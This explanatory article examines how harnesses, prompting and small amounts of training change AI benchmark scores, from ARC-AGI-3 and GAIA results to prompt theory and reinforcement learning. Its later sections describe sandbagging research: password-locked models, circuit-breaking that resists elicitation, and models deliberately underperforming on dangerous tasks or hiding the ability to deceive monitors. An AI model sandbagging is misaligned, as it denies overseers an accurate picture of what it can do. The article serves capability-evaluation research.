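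At first the official leaderboard gave every model the same short instructions and a deliberately minimal harness. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's own general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for one task. A test with Duke University supported this policy. Designers wrote a harness by hand that supplied a strategy for a game they knew. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

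### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.4%, but 7.8% was still low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had already searched recordings of GPT-5.5's games for reasoning failures. OpenAI's staff examined Sol's attempts the same way and concluded that the harness caused much of the model's confusion.

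OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early observations in long games.

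OpenAI rebuilt the harness using two general settings in its own API. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

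In METR's terms, this part of Sol's failure was spurious, since a small change to the harness fixed it. Not all of the failure was spurious, because Sol still scored about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, so Sol had not been trained for the conditions in the official harness. A model trained to rely on visible notes might gain less from the same change.

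The result started an argument because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set the official record at 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's 38.3% would put Sol ahead, but the scores don't show which model was better, because Sol's is for the public games and Opus 5's is official. Sol had scored higher on the public set than on the semi-private one with the same harness, so its improved score might have been lower on the official games. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, not the maximum, because it had little time.

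ARC Prize defended its common harness as the fairest basis for comparison. OpenAI's supporters could reply that a common harness might not put models on equal terms. People disputed whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked memory features Claude's interface already offered. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, then said that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. General settings were acceptable if the provider had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its customers could use them. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but accepted this as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

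### Making the model write a program of the game

Retaining the model's reasoning still leaves it to decide how to study the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, which they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes the model proceed roughly as follows:

1. Decide what the objects in the picture are and which of their properties matter.
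2. Write a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. Compare the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far, and correct it where they differ.
4. Use the program to plan a series of moves, then carry them out and revise the plan if something unexpected happens.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's memory settings, and 95.4% with Schema. By this measure, the choice of harness mattered more than several generations of models. The top official score on the semi-private set had risen by only about 7 points between the benchmark's launch and Sol's release.

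The 95.4% score is somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues ran each game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. They also used games that anyone could study in advance, and ARC Prize has not verified the score. The Duke result is a reason for caution, although a method of writing and testing programs should transfer to new games better than a strategy written for a single game.

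Other developers have divided the work in different ways. On ARC Prize's community leaderboard, self-reported scores on the public games range from 5.2% to 100%. One coding agent that writes and checks a program of each game has a reported score of 99.0%, at a cost of $400. A team of six agents with fixed roles, which also builds a program of the game, has a reported score of 38.1%, at a cost of $18,000. The entries use different models, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the harness, but they give little support to the idea that adding agents is enough to raise scores.

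### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on the semi-private games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other, the "provider adapter", keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each reasoning setting.

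| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points. With the provider adapter, all six scores were within 3.2 points of each other. With reasoning retained and effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness.

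Better memory may make effort less important, because a model that keeps its reasoning between moves has to discover how the game works only once. If the harness discards the reasoning after each move, the model has to rediscover this every time, and extra effort helps each time. But a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern, and only harder games could separate the two explanations.

The costs suggest that reasoning still helped after the scores had stopped rising. With the provider adapter, each increase in reasoning effort made the run cheaper, and the run at maximum effort cost about a quarter less than the run with no reasoning effort. Astra was probably reasoning more about each move and making fewer moves.

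Oddly, the model scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). Without private reasoning, the model may do more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the standard harness preserves. If it reasons a little in private, it may leave its conclusions there and lose them. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and its policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so some of the difference may be chance.

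Astra made up for part of the lost memory by taking notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans in a few symbols. A one-line note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

Astra could also build some of its own harness when it had somewhere to run code. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. Schema's designers had imposed a similar procedure on earlier models. If newer models adopt it without being told to, a harness that enforces it will add less.

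### How much of the upgrade came from the harness

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many readers compared this with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the provider adapter, and admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

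So 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% come from changing only the model, and the other 37 come from then changing Astra's harness. As with the image generators, the split depends on the order of the changes. Calculating it in the other order requires Sol's score with retained reasoning on the semi-private games, but that score is available only for the public games.

Even so, the available scores give a rough idea of whether better memory helps the stronger model more.

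| | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% | 62.7% |
| With the provider's memory features | 38.3% | 99.9% |
| Gain in points | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| Ratio of scores | × 2.9 | × 1.6 |
| Share of the shortfall removed | 29% | nearly 100% |

Measured in points, memory seems to help the better model more. Retained reasoning would have to add more than 37 points to Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games to reverse that result, and it added 25 on the public ones. Astra also gained almost as much as it could, so the ceiling may hide a larger difference. Measured by ratio, the memory features helped Sol more. The comparison is also weaker because OpenAI ran Sol's tests while ARC Prize ran Astra's, and the 99.9% is the best of six runs. With both harnesses at maximum effort, Astra gained 35.9 points.

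ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of score from then on because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. Scores from the provider adapter show how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. They are usually closer to the performance a paying customer gets, if the customer's software uses those features.

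The comparison is hard to repeat with later models because ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per release without naming the harness. It lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 96.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its score for GPT-6, 99.95%, is close to the provider-adapter result and far from the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, says GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a provider adapter to reach 100%.

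Scores this close to the maximum provide very little evidence of which of these models is better, or of how much any of them depends on its harness. Weaker recent models would be more informative. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is listed at 72.4% and Grok 4.7 at 10.1%, so both could score higher. Testing each with both harnesses would show whether retained reasoning still helps the stronger model more.

### Three harnesses on everyday research tasks

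Harnesses can also have large effects outside games. In an early example, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared low and high elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Starace reports that the score was 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. Because the comparison covers only one model, it can't show whether newer models depend less on elicitation.

Starace tested that question directly with five models and three harnesses. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants in which an agent may have to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. There were 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts at each. The harnesses divided the work differently:

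- ReAct is the standard single loop, in which the model alternates between planning and acting.
- Planner-actor-rater uses the same model in three roles. The planner splits up the task, the actor carries out each part, and the rater decides whether the work is finished or needs revision.
- Planner-then-executor makes the model write a complete plan without any tools. A fresh call then receives the plan and carries it out.

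Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that the strongest models would depend less on the harness. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness. A software fault spoiled some of the Claude runs, so the table includes two versions of the Level 2 figures.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
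|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction held at Level 1, where the difference shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest. It failed at Level 2, where Opus depended on the harness at least as much as Haiku did once the faulty runs were left out. Opus scored 84% with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct. The effect of the harness differed between models by far more than chance would explain, according to a statistical test for an interaction.

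Difficulty may account for the change between levels. Opus already scored 83% at Level 1 with ReAct, which left a better harness far fewer failures to correct than at Level 2. But GPT-5.5 was strong at both levels and its score changed little at either, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. Starace concludes that the model's family matters more than its strength, but it is hard to tell a family trait from a peculiarity of a single model when three of the models come from one developer and the other two from different developers.

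Three problems limit what can be concluded from the 28-point figure. The first is that Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software could not read, which ended the run. This happened mostly with the two structured harnesses, where about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs never finished. The 28-point figure leaves those runs out, which assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. That may be too generous if the fault tended to affect tasks that needed more web pages. Counting the unfinished runs as wrong cuts the difference to 14 points. Opus clearly depended on the harness in either case, but at 14 points the harness mattered less for Opus than for Haiku or Gemini. Whether Opus gained the most therefore depends on how the unfinished runs are counted.

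The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no web search tool or text editor, while both structured harnesses had search and an editor but no browser. Opus did about equally well with the two structured harnesses. In Starace's fitted model, they multiplied its odds of success by about 3.3 and 3.6 compared with ReAct. Most of Opus's 28 points could therefore come from having a search tool, and little from separate planning or reviewing. Haiku's result at Level 1 is better evidence that the structure matters. It scored only 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with planner-actor-rater, which had the same tools, perhaps because a weak model writes a bad plan and then follows it.

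Finally, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, because a pilot had shown that the cost of reasoning was hard to predict. With reasoning off, writing a plan first gives a model a chance to reason that it wouldn't otherwise have. With reasoning on, as most people would use these models for hard research, the planning step might add much less. The experiment therefore can't rule out that stronger models depend less on their harness when reasoning is on.

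More structured harnesses didn't always use more resources. At Level 2, agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 8.8 with planner-actor-rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. Agents in the two planner harnesses also recovered more often after a tool returned an error. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. The most expensive, Sonnet with planner-actor-rater, cost $1.20, though the software fault inflated that figure.

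### Whether the same model still wins

A buyer may care only whether the harness changes which model is best, and Starace's figures imply that it can. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 led Gemini by about 7 points with ReAct and by about 3 with planner-actor-rater, but trailed by about 4 with planner-then-executor. The software fault did not affect either model. With only 86 questions, though, leads of this size could easily be due to chance.

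*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran a much smaller test, with too few tasks to settle much. It tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, using four harnesses that differed only in their strategy setting. Depending on the harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 53% to 73%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 47% to 67%, and the much older GPT-4o from 40% to 67%. All three scored lowest with the ReAct strategy.

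The oldest model's score varied most between harnesses, but this is weak evidence that it depended most on the harness. Its range of 27 points is four tasks, compared with three for the others, and repeating a run could change a score by two tasks. Sonnet led GPT-4o by one task with the ordinary tool-calling harness and by two with ReAct.

The best-known evidence that rankings are stable comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which used a much larger collection of results, covering eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Its aim was to save money by testing new agents on only part of a benchmark. When a new agent used an unfamiliar harness, the partial test predicted its exact score less accurately but still predicted its rank well.

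This result is useful for making leaderboards cheaper, but it is weaker evidence about model upgrades than it may seem. The ranking compares agents, each a model combined with a harness. A short test can rank those combinations correctly even if two models would swap places in another harness. A stable ranking also doesn't show how large a lead is. A new model could beat the old one by 3 points in one harness and 30 in another, ranking above it in both, but users of the second harness would gain ten times as many points from the upgrade.

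*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured agreement between harnesses more directly. It used 30,859 runs from a set of nine agent benchmarks, and results from a second collection, to estimate how consistently different harnesses ranked the same models on the same tasks. The typical estimate ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 would mean complete reliability. Results from one harness are therefore a fair guide to which model will win in another on some benchmarks, but nearly useless on others. Buyers whose work resembles the less reliable benchmarks would need to test the candidate models in the harness they plan to use.

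According to Starace, METR treats its results on the length of tasks AI agents can complete as reasonable lower bounds, and warns that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. This difference may vary by model, since METR tuned some models' harnesses more than others.

Harnesses seem to matter less when the test isn't a long task. Gringras (2026), as summarised by Starace, compared six leading models in four configurations on safety benchmarks, with 62,808 results in total. When the evaluation format stayed the same, the choice of harness had only small effects on measured safety. Such benchmarks often test whether a model will go along with a harmful or misleading request, which may take only one reply and so leave little for the harness to store. An apparent harness effect may also come from a change in how the question or its answer is laid out.

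## What prompting cannot bring out

The Schema harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model, so the first score was far below the limit of Sol's ability. A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do with a given amount of help, and only if testers scored the chosen prompt on fresh tasks. An upper bound, the claim that no prompt would do better, is much harder to support because a failed search rules out only the prompts that someone tried.

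With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try them all. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt up to a certain length would bring a model's error on a task below a given level. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even when the task is a single question with a single answer. The proof is about the worst case, though, and uses a transformer built so that finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle. Optimizers such as GEPA can still find good prompts for real models, but they can't guarantee that a better one doesn't exist.

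A low score after a long search may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but needs a prompt nobody has found. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden skill and a missing one can look the same if testers compare only what models do. Testers can strengthen the case for an upper bound by showing that further training doesn't help either, or that their methods reliably recover skills that researchers have hidden on purpose. A theory of what prompts can change would also help, because it might rule out many prompts at once.

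### What a prompt can change inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between tokens. Each layer contains attention heads. For each token, a head assigns the preceding tokens weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average of the information from those tokens.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens to the shares when a prompt comes before the user's text. Suppose a head gives a word in the text a share *a* without the prompt, and the prompt, once added, takes a total share *p*. Then:

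new share for the word = (1 − p) × a

new output = (1 − p) × old output + p × v

If an attention head gives one word 0.6 of its attention and another 0.3, adding a prompt that takes half the attention reduces these shares to 0.3 and 0.15. The first word still counts twice as much as the second, whatever the prompt is. Further training can change that ratio because it changes the model's weights, which determine the shares.

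Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences with prefix-tuning, a method similar to prompting but more powerful. It puts vectors (lists of numbers) before the text in every layer of the model and adjusts them through training to get the best results. Every text prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so if no prefix can achieve a task, no text prompt can either.

A tiny transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Training all its weights further taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. A second model learned four tasks: sorting in ascending or descending order, and adding one or two to every number. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so the model did one more or less at random. Adding a prefix made it do the intended task, with an average accuracy of 90% to 98%.

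Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks scored 93% on a task it had never seen, sorting the numbers and then adding one. But it scored only 1% at replacing each number with the number of times it appeared, even though a two-layer transformer can do this perfectly. In a smaller model, Petrov and colleagues got 92% on this counting task with LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to the weights, and 0% with a prefix that had exactly as many adjustable values. The prefix therefore did not fail because it had too few adjustable values.

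On this evidence, a prompt can select and combine skills a model already has, but can't supply a missing one. Prompting an old model could therefore recover the part of an upgrade that comes from applying the right skills, but not the part that comes from new ones.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. The equations describe a single layer. A prompt changes the first layer's output, which affects attention in the next layer, and the effects grow more complicated with depth. Petrov and colleagues argue that these effects remain limited, but they have no general proof, and most of their experiments use toy problems. The analysis also assumes that the prompt comes before the text, so some of it may not apply to instructions that come after.

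The equations also compare attention over the same text, but asking a model to reason step by step changes the text, because the model then reads the steps it has written.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) used a network trained to predict tosses of coins that could have any bias, and tested whether prompts could adapt it to a case with only two possible coins. A prompt acts like a record of earlier tosses. A long record can make the network nearly certain of one bias, but no record can restrict it to exactly two. Soft prompts, which use vectors that need not correspond to any words, improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. Training the weights allowed a wider range of changes to the network's predictions.

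### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Ask, and it shall be given* (ICLR 2025) proves that a single fixed-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that one attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired.

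Both sets of results can be true because they concern different transformers. The proofs that prompting is powerful use a transformer designed to follow prompts. Petrov and colleagues state in their 2024 paper that their "pretrained" weights are "constructed rather than trained", and they think ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the weights needed for their most general result. The limits from 2023 apply when someone has a particular trained model and can change only the prompt.

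The powerful prompts also contain the answer. In the 2024 proof, the prefix lists the function's value at many sample points and the attention head estimates the values in between, so whoever writes the prefix must already know the function. The prefix may also have to be extremely long. In the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies the length used in the proof by about 2^378, a 114-digit number, though a better construction might need a far shorter prefix.

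Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer attention network with random weights and no training can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given the right soft prompt. The network had no skill to bring out, so the prompt must have supplied everything specific to the task. Success with an elaborate prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the ability to do the task. Prompts also supply what a model lacks in ordinary use, such as when a shop puts its returns policy in a chatbot's prompt.

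Text prompts are weaker than soft prompts. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers using text prompts of manageable length. One reason is that there are fewer short prompts than long answers, so some long answers have no short prompt that reliably produces them. When a prompt exceeds a certain length, the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. That length depends on the model, so the theorem doesn't show that prompts of ordinary length have this effect.

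### Skills hidden behind a password

Theory does not establish how often prompting fails to bring out a skill that a realistic model has. To measure this, researchers need a model whose true ability they know, which they can make by training it to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Its score with the password is the target, and an elicitation method succeeds if it reaches that score without the password.

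In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of model. Standard password-locked models are trained to give good answers with the password and bad ones without it. The second kind also goes through circuit-breaking, which is meant to make the lock harder to break. This extra training changes the model's internal activity as well as its words when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

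Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the real ability of both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

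Prompting did not bring out the model's programming skill, though the model certainly had it. A tester who had used only multiple-choice questions would have missed this and concluded that prompting was enough. One possible reason for the difference is that a program requires the model to keep performing well over hundreds of tokens, while a multiple-choice answer requires only a single choice.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to unlock a skill, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of it. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked too, though less reliably.

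Skills could be either easier or harder to elicit from locked models than from ordinary ones. A locked model has a complete skill and a single switch that turns it off, while an ordinary model that misreads a long contract may have only part of the skill it needs and no switch to find. But the ordinary model wasn't trained to resist elicitation, so a method that fails on a circuit-broken model might still work on it.

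*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that hold back because of goals they developed in training or their reasoning about the situation. The paper's hidden-skill models all came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and only one team tried to detect them. These experiments are good evidence that prompting can miss a skill, but poor evidence of how often it does so in the models people use.

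### Recovering performance by training a hundred numbers

If a tiny amount of training produces a large improvement, most of the skill was probably already in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested how little training is enough. The researchers trained only a random subset of a model's parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one they could close.

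Training just 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap. Training thousands to tens of thousands, a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical model, recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across subjects, answer formats, model sizes and model families.

The argument that the skill was already there rests on how little information so few parameters can hold. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters store 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text, which is far too little to hold a chemistry course. If training only those 100 parameters makes a model answer many more chemistry questions correctly, the knowledge of chemistry must have come from the rest of the model.

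That reasoning is strong for knowledge but weaker for simple procedures. "Sort in the opposite direction" is a very short instruction, but no trained prefix could make Petrov and colleagues' first model do it. They also used LoRA to teach a small model an entirely new counting task, adjusting no more values than a 12-vector prefix contains. A small amount of training can therefore teach a model a new task if the task is simple enough.

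Part of the gap exists because the pretrained-only model doesn't answer in the expected form. Closing that part shows that the model already had the knowledge but didn't usually give it in that form. It doesn't show that a finished chatbot, which already answers in the expected form, has half of its ability untapped, or that a text prompt could have the same effect as the training.

Counting parameters is a rough way to measure how much a model has learned, because one parameter can carry more useful information than another. *Excess Description Length* proposes measuring the information directly, counting only what helps on new examples. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applied this measure and found that when a model already had a skill, a few bits from a single example could often bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new skill produced a different pattern, so the measure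 could eventually let testers tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but isn't showing it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, restricted the form of the training instead. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal activity in the same way for every question. Any difference between the answers to two questions therefore has to come from the original model.

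Across 18 models and 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, these vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for standard LoRA training. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors used about 40,000 adjustable values and LoRA 9.2 million. Most of what training added was evidently a constant push towards abilities the model already had.

But constant vectors can also add new information. Gröger and colleagues invented an arbitrary letter cipher and a table of word pairs that no model could have known. The vectors learned these about as well as LoRA did, apparently by storing the table and relying on the model's existing ability to look things up. The researchers therefore count a skill as already present only if the vectors also work on questions outside the training data.

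These results make the limits on prompting look less severe in one respect. In the equations for a single layer, a prompt mostly pushes the output in a fixed direction, and a fixed push was nearly all that the models needed. But a text prompt can't provide the best push for every layer. When Gröger and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model, the internal changes depended more on the particular question, and the direction they shared was almost unrelated to LoRA's. Prompting and training can produce similar behaviour through different internal changes, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

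### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reasoning models are trained largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This could teach the model new ways of reasoning, or only make it use the ones it already had more reliably. If it only does the latter, someone with the older model could in principle get the same answers by trying enough times.

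A made-up example shows how the two accounts come apart. Suppose a pretrained-only model has a 5% chance per try on 80% of the problems in a test, and no chance on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 70% chance on 60% of the problems and none on the other 40%. With the formula for repeated sampling, the share of problems solved at least once is:

| Tries per problem | Pretrained-only | After reinforcement learning |
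|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is ten times as good on the first try, but the pretrained-only model overtakes it at 28 tries because it can solve more of the problems at least occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. For mathematics, the base models, which had only been pretrained, were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The reinforcement-trained versions solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more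 of the problems than its trained version within 128 tries.

During one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. On a set of competition problems, the untrained model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school mathematics problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound solution. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs that have to pass a set of tests are even harder to get right by chance.

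They also checked how likely the untrained model was to write the trained model's solutions. The probability was high, similar to that of the solutions the untrained model was most likely to write itself. This fits the view that training selected lines of reasoning the untrained model already had, but the check used only two problems.

Training on a stronger model's solutions can add abilities that repeated tries with the old model would not readily reproduce. After Qwen2.5-Math 7B was trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, it solved more problems than the original model, however many tries each was given.

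The conclusion may not hold for all reinforcement learning, partly because the number of problems solved within 256 tries depends on how varied the tries are, and this kind of training makes a model's answers more alike. A fall in that number may partly reflect less variety rather than lost ability. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model's output more random, until it was as varied as the untrained model's. The trained model's results improved slightly, but it still fell behind the untrained model when both had many tries.

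The training was also modest compared with that of the largest developers. The mathematics models learned from existing problem sets, one answer at a time, without tools or a chance to try things and see the results. When the researchers increased the number of tries per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better when given many tries. They leave open whether a model with far more training would eventually overtake the untrained one, and suggest that longer training and work over many turns might produce new abilities.

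*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a reply from June 2026, argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its pretrained-only version can do if the training problems are ordered from easier to harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a hard problem never earns a reward for it, so it learns nothing from it. If the model first learns to solve easier problems, it may begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and training can then build on those successes.

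Even a clear win for the trained model would not fully prove that training created a new ability. If the pretrained-only model fails a problem 1,000 times in a row, its chance of success per try is probably below about 0.3%, but it need not be zero. Yue and colleagues note that, with an astronomical number of tries, random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. A useful definition of a new ability therefore has to include a budget. For example, it could count only problems that the old model can't solve at any price a user would pay.

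For someone deciding whether to upgrade, having an independent way to check answers matters more than how the model got its skills. A programmer with dependable tests can run an old model 100 times and keep a program that passes. Someone asking for legal advice has no such test, so reasoning training would be just as valuable to them if it had only made existing skills reliable as if it had added new ones.

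### What evaluators can conclude

Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation that evaluators often mix. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model through prompting, building a harness or further training. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how well the model might perform on new inputs in actual use, some of which may bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing.

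To bound what people could achieve with a model, evaluators only need to match the skill, labour and access of the people they are worried about, not find the best possible prompt. If those people can only send text, a strong prompting team's results may be a fair estimate. If they can download the weights, evaluators also need to try fine-tuning, as the hidden programming skill in *The Elicitation Game* shows. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve and withdraw the model if the results become alarming, but withdrawal is no longer possible once the public has downloaded the weights.

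A skilled team is not enough for the second purpose, because the obstacle may lie in the model. The model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also have a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate how a person would respond when it could do better. Evaluators often prompt a "helpful-only" version, which developers have trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research thinks this training removes most kinds of underperformance but could miss a model that sandbags on only a few important tasks. It judged the models of its time incapable of sandbagging so selectively, but evaluators would have to check this again for each new model.

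A model that holds back may fall below the trend set by earlier models, or fail easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind. These signs are useful only for skills whose normal pattern is known. Nobody has a good idea of how well a model should be able to deceive a monitor that reads its internal activity, so a poor result there would not look suspicious.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is a stronger method, but it works only if the model also underperforms on the training examples, so that training has something to correct. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set. If the model sandbags only on secretly cooperating with other models, and that task is in the test set, training may never affect the sandbagging.

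The training also has to reward the model's best work. Training on human demonstrations may not do this, because models can succeed by methods that people don't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might give up a strategy that suits it and do worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the model must try a good strategy before training can reward it, and a sandbagging model might avoid trying one.

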